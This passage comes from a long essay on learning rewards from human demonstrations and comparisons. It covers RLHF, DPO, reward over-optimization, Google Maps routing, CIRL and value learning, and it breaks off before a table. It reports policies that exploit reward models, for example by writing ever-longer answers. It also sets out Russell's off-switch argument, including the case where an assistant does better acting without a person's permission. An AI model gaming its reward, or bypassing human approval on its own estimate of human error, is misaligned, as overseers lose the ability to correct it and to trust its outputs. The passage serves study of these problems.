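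This is good evidence that comparisons can make a policy better than its demonstrations, but weaker evidence that they are the better use of a labeler's time. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labeling, while the demonstrations were whatever summaries Reddit users had happened to write. The researchers acknowledge that they could not afford the obvious test, which was to train a model to imitate an equal amount of high-quality summaries.

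Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some of roughly 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking is efficient because ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

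Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The results for a model cloned from demonstrations are more relevant to the choice between demonstrations and comparisons. Labelers rated the original model lowest, the cloned model higher and the model trained on comparisons highest. As with the summaries, the last model had also been trained on demonstrations.

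### Removing the separate reward model

RLHF trains a reward model and a policy, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains only the policy.

The derivation starts from what RLHF tries to maximize, which is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the cloned model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved. It equals the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers y that the new policy gives to a prompt x. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes this total is

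π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

So the best policy takes the reference policy and shifts probability toward answers with high rewards. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

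The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)))

The right side depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so a developer can train the policy directly on people's choices. Sun and van der Schaar give a shorter version of the argument without the reference policy.

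Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B a probability of 10% each, and β is 0.5. The formula predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If people choose A, training might raise A to 20% and lower B to 5%. The gap in implied reward is then 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, and the prediction rises to 67%.

DPO therefore still learns a reward, but the reward is implicit in the policy, much as in IQ-Learn. It also does not generate new answers during training. Sun and van der Schaar describe it as more stable than RLHF and easier to tune, though a carefully tuned separate reward model can do better.

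### What people get wrong

Comparing complete outcomes leaves some of inverse reinforcement learning's ambiguity about the reward, because potential shaping does not change which of two trajectories with the same start and end is preferred. For single answers to a prompt, the reward is ambiguous only by an added constant. Ouyang and colleagues set this constant so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

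Disagreement between raters is harder to deal with. In the summary project, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed at almost the same rate. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some disagreement, because it treats close calls as coin flips. But it gives very little probability to someone picking the worse of two very different options, which tired or careless people sometimes do. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

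More data tends to average out random errors but not shared ones. The summary project's reward model learned to give longer summaries higher scores. When labelers' edits improved a summary but shortened it, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

Raters also don't represent everyone. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligned the model with a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, not with any broader notion of human values. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, but both groups came from the same labeling companies.

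### When the policy exploits the reward model

A policy trained hard enough on a reward model will produce answers that the model scores too highly. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training summarization policies to different degrees and asking people to judge the summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but with more, the predicted quality kept rising while people's preference for them fell. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

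Human judgments are too expensive for mapping this curve in detail, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labeled the comparisons, a second reward model learned from the labels, and the researchers tracked both scores as they optimized against the second one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

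R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a is 2 and b is 1, the score peaks at 2.7 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d reaches 7.4.

The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy, raised the score on the learned reward at a given distance from that policy but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty may still help by keeping the policy from moving too far, but stopping training early could do the same.

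DPO is also prone to over-optimization, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula above also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. Sun and van der Schaar cite work in which DPO was more robust to over-optimization than RLHF, which is consistent with these results.

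The newest evidence concerns how much data it takes to support a given amount of optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, allowing more divergence only gives the policy room to exploit errors. With a small K, extra comparisons go to waste. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

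Adding data helps slowly because the achievable improvement depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from about 8 to 12.6, which increases the achievable improvement by only about 25%. Two things limit how well this applies in practice. The mathematical model assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset, but reward models are meant to generalize to those answers. Also, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment can't measure the effect of errors that human raters share.

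### What scores the answers in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several ways to score a language model's output.

| Source of the score | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | People choose between answers, and a reward model learns from the choices | Slow, and raters share biases |
| AI-generated judgments | A language model or existing reward model chooses between answers | The judge's own errors |
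| Written rubrics | A grader, often a language model, checks an answer against a list of criteria | Anything the list leaves out |
| Automatic checks | A program compares a result with the known answer or runs tests on code | Few tasks have such a check |

Automatic checks depart furthest from IRL because they involve no reward learning. Someone writes the rule, as engineers did before IRL, and reinforcement learning trains the model to satisfy it. Sun and van der Schaar cite DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, as evidence that rule-based or learned rewards can produce long chains of reasoning and self-correction that are hard to get from imitation. They note that most tasks outside mathematics and coding have no such rule.

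Rubrics handle some of the cases in between. For a question about reaching an airport in a wheelchair, a rubric might give three points for a route without steps, two for a correct travel time and none for a cheerful tone. Writing the standard down makes it explicit and easy to revise. But rubrics also bring back the problem of hand-made features, since a grader that follows the rubric will ignore a closed elevator if nobody thought to list it.

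AI judges are attractive mainly because they are fast. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of human work to collect about 65,000 comparisons, so the 300,000 that Aouad and colleagues used would have been a very large project for human judges.

How much human comparison data still matters is hard to measure because developers rarely disclose what share of their training signal comes from people. It probably matters least in mathematics and coding, and most where quality is a matter of taste or users' wishes are hard to write down. Developers also need human judgments to check whether an AI judge agrees with people. If the benefit of more data grows only logarithmically, a modest set of careful human judgments may be more useful than its size implies.

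### Is RLHF a form of inverse reinforcement learning?

Sun and van der Schaar classify RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They describe text generation as an MDP with a missing reward, which RLHF infers from human data, and they count DPO as IRL too. T-REX learns from rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, and its creators also present it as IRL. *TROFI* (2025), which reuses T-REX's training objective to add rewards to a fixed set of recordings, has "inverse reinforcement learning" in its full title.

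The case against counting preference learning as IRL is that IRL, as Arora and Doshi define it, explains demonstrated trajectories, and a choice between two clips doesn't show how to do the task. Christiano and colleagues introduced preferences as an alternative to IRL for behavior that people can't demonstrate. They called their setup an instance of cooperative IRL, but that is a broader framework, in which a person who knows the reward interacts in some way with a robot that doesn't. Sun and van der Schaar's own classification is also inconsistent. One of their tables puts RLHF, DPO and T-REX under preference-based reinforcement learning, in a separate row from IRL, and lists behavior cloning as an IRL method although it learns no reward.

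Whether practitioners abandoned IRL depends on how broadly the term is defined. Under a broad definition, IRL became a standard part of training chatbots, but under a narrow one, language-model developers never adopted it. The definition also affects which earlier results seem to apply. Problems that come from a wrong model of the person carry over to RLHF, because the Bradley-Terry model is also a guess about how people choose, but the heavy computation of nested planning does not.

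The narrow definition of IRL is more useful for explaining the shift. IRL and RLHF both infer a reward, so that can't explain why RLHF spread so much further. Counting RLHF as IRL can also make its success look like support for inferring goals from demonstrations. But RLHF uses demonstrations to train the starting policy by cloning, and it learns the reward from people's choices.

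## Which advantages of an explicit reward were borne out?

Two of the five promised advantages are well supported. A planner that already knows the dynamics can reuse a learned reward for new destinations, and rewards learned from people can capture goals that nobody could write down, though most of the evidence for the second advantage comes from comparisons. Support for the other three is weaker. Learning a reward sometimes reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but in recent theory it has no general advantage over cloning. Learners that outperformed their demonstrators usually had information besides the demonstrations. People who inspected learned rewards mostly found errors in their own maps and training methods, and learned less about what anyone wanted.

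### Transfer to new destinations: Google Maps

AIRL showed that a learned reward can still work after the dynamics change in simulated mazes and robots. The best real-world evidence concerns an easier change, a new destination on the same roads. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) describe a route reward that Google trained for its map service. They believed theirs was the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

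The road network has 200 million states, each a road segment, and the actions are turns. The learner trained on 110 million routes from trips people made with the app's navigation running. Its inputs also included each segment's predicted travel time, length, speed limit, surface and road type. Training the worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years. The researchers then used trips from other dates to measure how often the highest-reward route exactly matched the driver's.

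| How the route was chosen | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine cities | Mopeds and scooters, nine cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted time | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Predicted time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weighted sum of features | Not tested | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned neural network | Not tested | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned network plus a separate number for each segment | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

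More than half of the improvement for drivers in the nine cities came from the last step, which gave every road segment its own adjustable number. That brought the worldwide reward to about 360 million parameters, far from the succinct definition of a task that Ng and Russell had in mind. Each number helps with every trip along its segment, whatever the destination, but it can't help on roads that open later. The choice of algorithm mattered much less, since maximum-entropy IRL, Bayesian IRL and the team's own method were within one percentage point of one another with the largest type of reward.

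Routing suits an explicit reward unusually well. The dynamics are known and deterministic, and standard shortest-path algorithms quickly find the best route for any reward. The reward also stays the same wherever the driver is going. On a map with 10,000 junctions and 4 actions at each, a reward table has 40,000 entries, while a policy table covering every destination needs 400 million.

A neural network could store such a policy more compactly, but it would have to run at every step of every requested route, which Barnes and colleagues consider too slow for many online services. With a reward, Google can score each segment once, store the scores in a database and run a fast graph search for each request.

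Training still required planning inside the learning loop. To reduce the work, the team developed Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, which handles each recorded trip in four steps.

1. Use a shortest-path algorithm to find the value of the best route from every segment to the trip's destination under the current reward.
2. Starting from those values, run H sweeps of the soft-value equations that maximum-entropy IRL uses.
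3. Build a policy that chooses probabilistically for the next H steps and then simply follows the best route.
4. Compare this policy's routes with the recorded one and adjust the reward.

An unlimited H gives maximum-entropy IRL, an H of 1 gives a form of Bayesian IRL, and an H of 0 gives an older maximum-margin method. An H of 10 produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may weigh all their options over the next few turns and approximate the rest. That is plausible, but the differences in accuracy were small, so they are weak evidence about how people think.

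They also considered choosing among the roughly five routes that the Maps service already returned for each request, much as Motional's planner chooses from a short list of paths. They rejected the idea because the driver's actual route was often not among those Maps routes.

The team trained a separate reward for each region of the world. When they used one region's reward in another, accuracy fell. Drivers in the two places may want different things, or the same feature may mean something different, as when "unpaved" describes a smooth gravel road in one country and a muddy track in another. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but either one makes it risky to move a reward to a new population.

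The study is strong evidence that a learned reward can beat hand-tuned penalties, but it has no behavior cloning baseline, so it can't show that learning a reward beat imitation. The case against cloning here rests on the engineering argument about destinations, which is convincing for a service that must find routes between any two points on Earth but much weaker for a robot that does one job. The recorded drivers were also using navigation, so many were probably following a route an app had suggested. Matching those routes partly measures agreement with earlier recommendations.

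### Predictions under new policies: structural estimation in economics

Economists have long inferred payoffs from people's sequences of choices. They call this structural estimation, which Barnes and colleagues list as an earlier name for IRL. In a well-known 1987 study by John Rust, a bus company's maintenance manager decided each month whether to replace an engine, weighing the price of a new one against the higher maintenance costs of the old one. Rust's program guessed these costs, solved for the best replacement plan, compared the plan with the company's records and revised the guess. It therefore had to plan inside the learning loop, as classic IRL does.

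Economists accepted that computation because they wanted to predict what people would do if conditions changed. If the price of an engine never varied in the records, a policy cloned from them gives no basis for predicting how many engines the company would buy if the price doubled. With explicit payoffs, an economist can raise the replacement cost, solve for the best plan again and predict the number.

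In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published a shortcut that avoids most of the repeated planning. The records already show how often the manager replaces an engine at each mileage, so an economist can estimate those probabilities first. If he replaces engines with 200,000 miles on them in 10% of months, and his choices follow the soft-optimal model, then replacing must be worth log(0.1 / 0.9), or about 2.2 points less than keeping the engine. The same records show what he tends to do in later months, so a program doesn't have to work that out by planning. The value of each state becomes

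V(s) = Σₐ P(a | s) × [r(s, a) − log P(a | s) + γ × average of V(s′)]

where P comes from the records and stays fixed while the economist tries different payoffs r. With P fixed, the equations for V are linear. A computer can do the hard part of solving them once and reuse it for every guess at the payoffs. In exchange, the method depends on accurate probabilities, and these are noisy at mileages that appear only a few times in the records. Predicting behavior under new conditions still takes a full plan, but only one for each prediction.

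Reward ambiguity limits which of these predictions an economist can trust. In the earlier hallway example, going left earned 10 and going right earned 4, and a shaped reward moved those points from the rooms' exits to the doors. If someone adds a fee of 7 at the left door, going left earns 3 under both the true reward and the shaped one, so both correctly predict that people will go right. But if someone instead swaps the rooms behind the doors, the shaped reward predicts the wrong choice.

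Economists can therefore predict the effect of a new fee or subsidy fairly safely, provided they know how many units of reward the money is worth. Predicting the effect of a change in where actions lead is riskier. Both predictions also assume that people understand the new policy and that their preferences stay the same once it takes effect.

### Do rewards take fewer demonstrations to learn?

GAIL learned several simulated tasks from a handful of demonstrations, too few for cloning to do well, but it needed millions of simulated steps. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the most recent theoretical answer to whether IRL needs fewer demonstrations in general. They bound both the error in the reward's weights and the divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions of trajectories. If the reward is a sum of features with d weights, the dynamics are deterministic and the expert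 fits the model, this divergence shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also prove that no method can learn the weights at a substantially faster rate in this setting.

Foster, Block and Misra had proved in 2024 that cloning has the same rate for policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of d features. Earlier error bounds for IRL were worse, shrinking only as 1/√n, so the new result brings IRL's guarantee level with cloning's, not ahead of it.

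Which method needs fewer demonstrations then depends on whether the reward or the policy has the shorter description. The commuter's reward might have three weights, while a table of her action probabilities on a 10,000-junction map has 30,000 free entries. If the bounds are a fair guide, cloning that table would take about 10,000 times as many trips. A cloned policy could also need only a few weights if its inputs included the driving time, queues and tolls still ahead after each turn, but computing those inputs would require a planner. The opposite case is a driver who turns left at every junction. Her policy is trivial to copy, but there may be no weights on time, queues and tolls that explain it.

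The comparison leaves out computing time, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour did no experiments. It still supports the original intuition about rewards, but only for tasks where a simple goal requires complicated behavior.

### When judging is simpler than producing

It is less obvious that the reward is simpler than the policy in a language model, because developers often train the reward model and the policy from the same network. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why anyone should train a reward model at all. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and the answers a policy generates during reinforcement learning add no new human judgments.

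Learning an explicit reward first provably gains nothing in an idealized case, where the reward models under consideration are exactly those that some policy could express through its log-probabilities, and training always finds the best solution. RLHF and direct training on the comparisons then produce the same policy. For example, if the reward that best fits people's choices puts answer A 0.69 points above answer B, the soft-optimal policy makes A twice as likely as B. Direct training fits the policy's log-probabilities to the same choices, so it also makes A twice as likely.

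Training a reward model first still helped in their experiments, where Pythia language models learned to summarize Reddit posts. The offline method used DPO to train a policy directly on human comparisons. The online method first trained a reward model on those comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained it to favor the summary with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. Both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and training settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method consistently won, and its win rate stayed about 10 to 12 percentage points higher as the researchers varied the amount of data. Adding an online round even improved a policy already trained with DPO, with no new human data.

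Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More generated samples make training easier | Almost triple the training data for the online method | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train everything on summaries from a single model | An online round still improved the DPO policy |
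| Judging a summary is simpler than writing one | Use a reward model much smaller than the policy | It selected summaries about as well as a full-sized one |
| Judging a summary is simpler than writing one | Ask for two-word summaries | The online method gained about 1 point at most |
| Judging a summary is simpler than writing one | Score summaries by word overlap with a human-written one | The online method gained nothing |

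They favor the last explanation. They mention mazes only as a task where a reward model can learn from more varied data than a policy can, but a maze also shows how judging can be simpler than producing. A reward model only has to learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is better than anything else, while a policy has to learn which way to go in every cell. If neural networks can learn simple functions from less data, developers benefit from training the reward model first. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best under some simple reward model, which is a much smaller set than all possible policies.

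DPO doesn't get this benefit, even though it learns an implicit reward. That reward scores each word by what the word makes possible later, so it behaves like a Q-function and is about as complicated as the policy. In the experiments, reward models built from word-by-word scores also predicted held-out preferences worse than ordinary reward models did.

The last two rows of the table test two cases where judging should lose its advantage. One is two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write. The other is scoring by overlap with a human-written summary, where a perfect judge would need to know that summary for every post and could simply copy it. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve, and a reward model that has never seen the human-written summary of a new post may be too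 poor a judge to help.

The evidence comes from a single task, and it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. It is still the best modern support for Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is simpler than the policy. The practical advice differs from theirs, because here the reward was learned from comparisons.

### Rewards from demonstrations of text

A closer test of IRL is to learn the reward from example answers and compare the result with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn so that it minimizes, on average over the demonstrations,

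−log π(a | s) + λ × (log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′))²

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in parentheses is the reward implied by the policy, in the form Cao and colleagues derived, so the second term discourages large implied rewards. The second term also ties each word's probability to the value of the text that follows. Setting λ to zero reduces the method to ordinary fine-tuning.

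This version needs no generated text during training, so it adds little computation. An update took 196 milliseconds on the smallest T5 model and 1,355 on the largest, compared with 189 and 1,031 for fine-tuning. On summarization, translation and school mathematics, it improved task scores slightly and the variety of answers more. Task scores improved more with smaller datasets and longer answers. GAIL was harder to use, because it had to start from a fine-tuned T5 model and was very difficult to stabilize on PaLM 2.

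Wulfmeier and colleagues also let the model generate its own text during training, which made its answers more varied but barely improved the task score. They plausibly suggest that this is because a language model usually can't delete a bad word, so training on its own text can't teach it to undo a mistake the way a driver can steer back into her lane.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested a more explicit reward on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a newer model than T5 or PaLM 2. Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, which were answers for either adults or children. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features: its helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another language model, its length, and its mix of topics. The policy trains against a classifier, as in GAIL, but the classifier receives only these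 features, so a person can inspect what it rewards.

The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original Qwen2.5, leaving out ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | Not reported |
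| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | Not reported |

PARED alone did better than fine-tuning with 500 demonstrations but worse with 4,000, as expected if learning a reward takes fewer demonstrations than imitation. Combining the two did best at both sizes, which suggests that the learned reward works better as a supplement to imitation than as a replacement for it.

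The comparison isn't quite fair to fine-tuning, though, because PARED also uses another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The original Qwen2.5 reached 72.4% when trained on the plain average of those two scores, about the same as with PARED alone, so the demonstrations seem to have contributed little in that case. After fine-tuning, PARED did far better than the plain average on Qwen2.5. But on Gemma 3, another small model, the plain average did better, by 75.9% to 61.8%.

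The results also depended heavily on the feature list. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from it, PARED alone rose from 72.1% to 84.6%, better than fine-tuning. A developer without a reliable judge would have had trouble noticing that length was a bad choice of feature.

Other recent methods learn by contrasting demonstrations with a model's own answers. Wiliński and colleagues describe RARO, a 2025 method that trains a critic on pairs of expert and model answers, for tasks where no program can check the result. Generating these answers doesn't guarantee a benefit, however. A 2024 method called SPIN treats each demonstration as preferable to the model's own answer to the same prompt, but Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple variant of SPIN makes the same updates, on average, as ordinary fine-tuning.

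### Performance above the demonstrator

It is unclear whether PARED's policies were better than their demonstrator, GPT-5.1, because the win rates compare them with the original Qwen2.5 instead. The Google Maps study couldn't detect such an improvement either, since it counts a route better than the driver's as a miss.

Learners that clearly surpassed their demonstrations also learned from other information. T-REX used rankings, the summarization models used human comparisons, and VPT learned to make diamond tools from a programmed reward. Abbeel and Ng hoped that a planner could succeed where the expert had made mistakes, but that requires identifying the mistakes, and the demonstrations don't label them. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a learner with only recordings also can't try behavior absent from its data, which makes it hard to improve on the demonstrator.

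### Reading a learned reward

Inspecting a reward has helped people find mistakes in map data. Barnes and colleagues checked the road segments with the largest individual values in their reward. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private property because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road, so the learner gave the gated segment a large bonus, which cancelled the map's penalty. In Spokane, the learner gave a large penalty to a segment that the map marked as drivable even though a row of flexible posts blocked it.

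These discoveries are useful to a map company, but they are about roads rather than preferences. Read literally, the Nottingham bonus would mean that drivers enjoy passing through a gate. A reader had to look at the street itself to interpret the bonus.

PARED's explicit features exposed a fault in training. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and kept it fixed while the policy trained on its output. The coefficients on length were +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, so a policy could raise its reward by writing more. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the policy's answers as more typical of the expert than the expert's own, and the win rate was 58.1%. When the researchers kept refitting the classifier to the policy's latest answers, the average length stayed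 near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%.

Anyone reading the answers would have seen them getting longer, but the coefficients showed why and gave the researchers something specific to fix. Even this small reward is not easy to interpret, though, because the coefficient on length alone doesn't give the full effect of a longer answer. The classifier also uses the square of each of the eight features and the product of every pair, which makes 44 coefficients in total.

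A reward inside a large network has no named coefficients to inspect, so Wulfmeier and colleagues measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of answers matched the ranking given by standard quality scores. The rank correlation was 0.64 with one measure of summary quality and 0.43 for translation, but only 0.17 for mathematics, where the score depends entirely on the final number. Rewards derived from ordinary fine-tuning had correlations close to zero. The check is informative, but it requires a quality score that someone already trusts.

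Reward ambiguity remains a problem even for a short list of weights. One fitted model may subtract four points for a toll, but it takes other evidence to show that the commuter dislikes tolls that much. These are only a few examples, and an independent reader might find less, since all of them come from people inspecting their own systems.

### Goals that nobody can write down

This promise has the strongest support. Systems trained on people's comparisons learned to do good backflips and give helpful answers without anyone writing a formula for either. Demonstrations have also worked for setting weights that engineers would otherwise have tuned by hand. The driving planners of the 2010s are one example. Another is Google's learned weighted sum, which matched drivers' routes 2.8 percentage points more often than the hand-tuned penalties did in the nine test cities. PARED learned different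 rewards for adults and children from the same eight features, without anyone deciding how much more caution a child's answer needed.

In the cases that used demonstrations, people still specified part of the goal by hand. They chose the features, and Google started training from the hand-tuned penalties. IRL was good at working out how much each consideration should count, but it did not discover considerations its inputs left out.

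## What does the record imply for value learning as a route to alignment?

Value learning is an attempt to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act in line with people's wishes and values. The record is strong evidence against one version of it, in which a machine works out what people value from recordings of their behavior. It is much weaker evidence against the version Stuart Russell now defends, in which the machine stays uncertain about what people want and keeps learning from them as it works. Hardly anyone has built such a system.

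### Machines that are unsure what people want

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell objects to the usual way of building AI systems, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that people can rarely specify their objectives completely outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, and that a capable machine with the wrong objective would have reason to resist correction. He proposes three principles instead:

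1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

The third principle comes from IRL. The second is the basis for Russell's claim that people could keep control of such machines.

Suppose an assistant could swap the commuter's parking permit for a train pass. It estimates an 80% chance that she would gain 10 points and a 20% chance that she would lose 20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points on average. If the assistant proposes the swap first, she will reject it only when it would hurt her, so the average rises to 8. An assistant that already knew what she wanted would gain nothing by asking. Russell cites a 2017 result that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never loses by letting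 that person switch it off.

That argument depends on how often she decides correctly. If she makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, the expected value of asking her is 8 − 12e. If she is wrong more than a third of the time, an assistant that knows this does better by acting without permission. So the case for human control also depends on an accurate model of human error.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

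*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a game between a person and a robot. They act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over possible values of θ, which it updates as it watches her. Researchers now usually call these games assistance games.

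Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee to explain how this differs from fitting a reward to recorded behavior. A robot that adopted the reward it inferred from a woman's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot's objective is always her reward, so it would try to get coffee for her. Watching passively is also a poor way to learn, because someone making coffee efficiently never shows where the spare supplies are. In the game, both benefit if the robot learns, so she has a reason to explain and it has a reason to ask.

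Their worked example shows why a teacher may deliberately perform below her best. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert working alone would make two staples. A robot that sees two staples and takes them as her best effort will estimate that she values staples three times as much as paperclips, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

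Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random rewards, in which a robot using maximum-entropy IRL did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. But the teacher was a program, and they acknowledge that it's infeasible to program a real person to follow the best joint strategy. The basic game also assumes that θ never changes, but Russell lists changing preferences among the main open problems, as well as how to weigh different people's interests.

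### Why more data may not be enough

Learning what someone wants in one task is much easier than learning human values as a whole. Paul Christiano, who later led the first work on preference learning from video clips, made this distinction in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He expected IRL to work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company. IRL's successes since then have been in narrow domains of this kind, route choice and driving.

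Christiano's main argument is that the difficulty would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. He imagines a learner with unlimited computation and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants, and he considered even this problem wide open. Copying the table would imitate her perfectly, but doing better than she does requires identifying her mistakes, which the table doesn't mark. Choosing the model that best predicts her actions doesn't help, because the most accurate model reproduces her mistakes too.

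Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a formal version of this point. It also fits the experiments, in which learners clearly outperformed their demonstrators only when they had additional information. Christiano also expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behavior and imitations of experts without solving this problem, which has largely proved correct for language models. But his argument doesn't establish how accurate the model of human error has to be, and a rough one might be enough for a machine that can ask before doing anything drastic.

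### Wrong models of people

Steinhardt and Evans describe more ordinary ways a learner can misread someone. If a person walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk. A learner that wrongly believes someone could have taken an action may conclude that she avoided it because she dislikes it.

Google's route reward is an example of this last mistake. It penalized a road in Spokane as if drivers disliked it, when they were avoiding it because posts blocked the way. The penalty helped predict drivers' routes, so testing predictive accuracy would not have exposed the error. If the city removed the posts, the penalty would still send people the long way around.

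Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. One model assumed that she planned well apart from random errors. After she had waited six days, it assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished, its estimate only returned to about where it had started, because it now treated her whole record as noise. A second model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to immediate costs, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. It did better because the researchers had included the right bias among its options.

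Long plans make such errors harder to detect. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a learner that infers she enjoys boring work will predict 99% of her days correctly. A learner that infers the goal correctly but gets a few details of her plan wrong could easily score lower.

One of Steinhardt and Evans's concerns was that people's actions would be hard to recover from video. This now looks less serious, because VPT later recovered the key presses of Minecraft players. But the key presses don't show why the players made them. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a pilot hits back at an attacker, and even a perfect label for the punch wouldn't show whether it expressed his values or was a reflex.

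### An attempt to learn people's biases

If nobody can list every human bias, a learner might infer the biases and the reward together. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with 12 simulated demonstrators in small mazes. Of the first six, one planned optimally, one looked only a short way ahead, two overvalued immediate rewards, and two misjudged the chance that a move would go wrong. The other six planned in the same ways but with random errors.

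The learner represented the demonstrator's planning with a neural network that takes a maze and a reward and produces a policy. Shah and colleagues trained it in two ways. In the first, they gave the learner 7,000 mazes with known rewards, from which it learned how the demonstrator planned, and it then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the second, they gave it none of the rewards. It started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

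The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward a perfect planner earned when it used the inferred rewards.

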